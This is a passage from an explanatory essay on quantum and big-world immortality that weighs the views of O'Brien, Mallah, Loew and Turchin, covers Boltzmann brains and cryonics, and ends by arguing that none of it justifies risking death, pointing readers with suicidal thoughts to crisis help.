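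This shows that the immortalist's question makes sense, but not that anyone should act on the answer. A soldier could ask what he will do after the war if he survives. When planning his career, he would be right to ignore the futures in which he dies, but he would be wrong to ignore them when deciding whether to volunteer for a dangerous mission.

O'Brien replies that critics who say this are making a claim about what people ought to value, which physics can't support. He thinks there may be no fact of the matter, so he asks which attitude people could live with. In his story, scientists discover that a popular kind of fusion reactor should have instantly destroyed the Earth many times over in the past twenty years. The survivors are terrified at first, but most come to feel safe after years in which nothing happens. He concludes that immortalism fits human nature better. But people who live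 beside a volcano also stop being afraid without being any safer, and the people in the story are dead in nearly all of the measure.

His argument about evidence is stronger. O'Brien notes that many physicists explain why the laws of nature allow life by supposing that there are many universes and that we could only find ourselves in a suitable one. He argues that anyone who accepts this should agree that a person who survives the device has evidence for many worlds. Mallah accepts the explanation of why the laws allow life, but usually rejects the inference from survival. If 200 people among 10 billion faced one run of the device, about 100 would survive whether there was one world or many, so a survivor's existence doesn't favour either. He makes an exception for a sole observer who survives a long series of runs, since in a single world there would probably be nobody left. Even she would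 have no reason to expect to survive the next run.

In *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses Everett's Multiverse*, Sagona-Stophel (2023) assumes that quantum immortality doesn't follow from standard quantum mechanics. It requires an added "no death rule", by which observers never find themselves in branches where they are dead. Somebody could equally add a rule that observers tend to avoid branches in which they see red. O'Brien would deny that he is adding any such rule, because he asks a narrower question. But someone who gladly gets into the box, expecting the device to leave her unharmed, is behaving as if the no death rule were true.

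### Duplicates in a very large universe

A similar argument works without quantum branches. If space is infinite and matter is arranged more or less at random, every possible arrangement of a human brain occurs somewhere. Bostrom used this idea to argue that pain still counts when it is repeated. Tegmark estimated in 2003 that your nearest double is about 10^(10^28) metres away. When Ruth dies of a heart attack, a distant woman whose brain is in exactly the same state, with all of Ruth's memories, will recover from hers. Believers in big-world immortality say that Ruth should expect to carry on as that woman.

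Ruth has a weaker link to this woman than to a survivor in another quantum branch, whose thoughts come from Ruth as she was before the branches split. Nothing in Ruth's brain ever affected the distant woman, who matches her only by chance. Ruth therefore lives on in her only if survival doesn't require a causal link. Turchin thinks it doesn't, so he sees no important difference between the two cases.

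Mallah doesn't think distance matters either, but he draws the opposite conclusion. If identical people on many identical planets all run the same deadly risk, half of them die, and the survivors are no better off for it. Like Bostrom, he thinks we can trust our evidence only if the number of copies matters. In an infinite universe, some minds form by chance, with false memories. Our only reason to assume that we evolved instead is that evolution produces far more copies of each kind of mind than chance does.

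Christian Loew's *Boltzmannian Immortality* (2017) applies the idea to the distant future. Ludwig Boltzmann, a nineteenth-century physicist, explained heat by the random motion of molecules. Ten molecules bouncing in a box will all be in the left half in about one of every 1,024 observations. For 100 molecules, the figure is about one in 10^30, but given endless time it would still happen, and so would far less likely arrangements. Loew argues that, on plausible assumptions about physics, exact duplicates of us will almost surely form long after we die. He concludes that if it is possible to survive death at all, we almost surely will.

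The "if" is important, because these duplicates would have no causal link to Ruth either. They might also have very short lives. A small fluctuation is enormously more likely than a large one, so chance would produce a lone brain in empty space, which would die almost at once, far more often than a healthy woman in a comfortable house. Ruth would then have to rely on further duplicates to continue each of these last moments, and it is hard to see why anybody would look forward to that.

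### Would somebody rescue the survivors?

Turchin takes both kinds of immortality seriously and accepts that they could trap someone in long suffering. He thinks the suffering is unlikely to last, because surviving naturally for thousands of years on the edge of death is so improbable that almost any other way of surviving is more likely. Aliens might arrive with a cure. More plausibly, the sufferer would find she had been living in a simulation, or that a superintelligent AI had revived her from cryonic storage.

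Suppose that Ruth is dying and has a 50 percent chance of surviving each further hour. After 20 hours, about a millionth of her measure is still alive and dying. If one in a million of the Ruths who died is later revived, the revived Ruths are about as numerous as those still dying at 20 hours, and soon afterwards they make up nearly all the Ruths. If preservation gives her a 5 percent chance of revival, as in the earlier example, the revived Ruths outnumber the dying ones in less than five hours. A believer in quantum immortality should therefore find cryonics much more attractive than other people do.

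The rescue has to come from someone who wants to help and can. It also has to produce someone who continues Ruth, and on the brain-continuity view, scanning her brain or simulating her wouldn't do that. She would also still have to endure the hours before rescue becomes the most likely way to survive.

Believers and critics should also choose differently in the earlier example, where refusing preservation lowered Ruth's overall chance of a hostile revival but raised the hostile share of her revivals. A critic who cares mainly about avoiding torture should choose cremation, because it lowers the overall chance. A believer doesn't count the futures in which she stays dead, so only the share matters to her. She has more to fear than the critic whatever she chooses, but she should choose preservation because it lowers that share.

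### No reason to risk death

None of these arguments is a reason to risk death. If Mallah and Papineau are right, dying is as great a loss as people have always thought, however many branches there are. If believers in quantum immortality are right, anyone who does something deadly should expect to survive with terrible injuries, since nine out of ten survivors are maimed in the example of the crises. Turchin, who thinks quantum immortality may well be true, calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

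A person's family would also lose her in almost every branch. O'Brien accepts that an immortalist who wants to stay alive for the people she loves must consider all the branches, including those where they are left without her. Mallah wrote his paper partly because some people in online discussions had considered acting on the idea. Anyone having thoughts of suicide, for this or any other reason, should talk to a doctor or a crisis line straight away.
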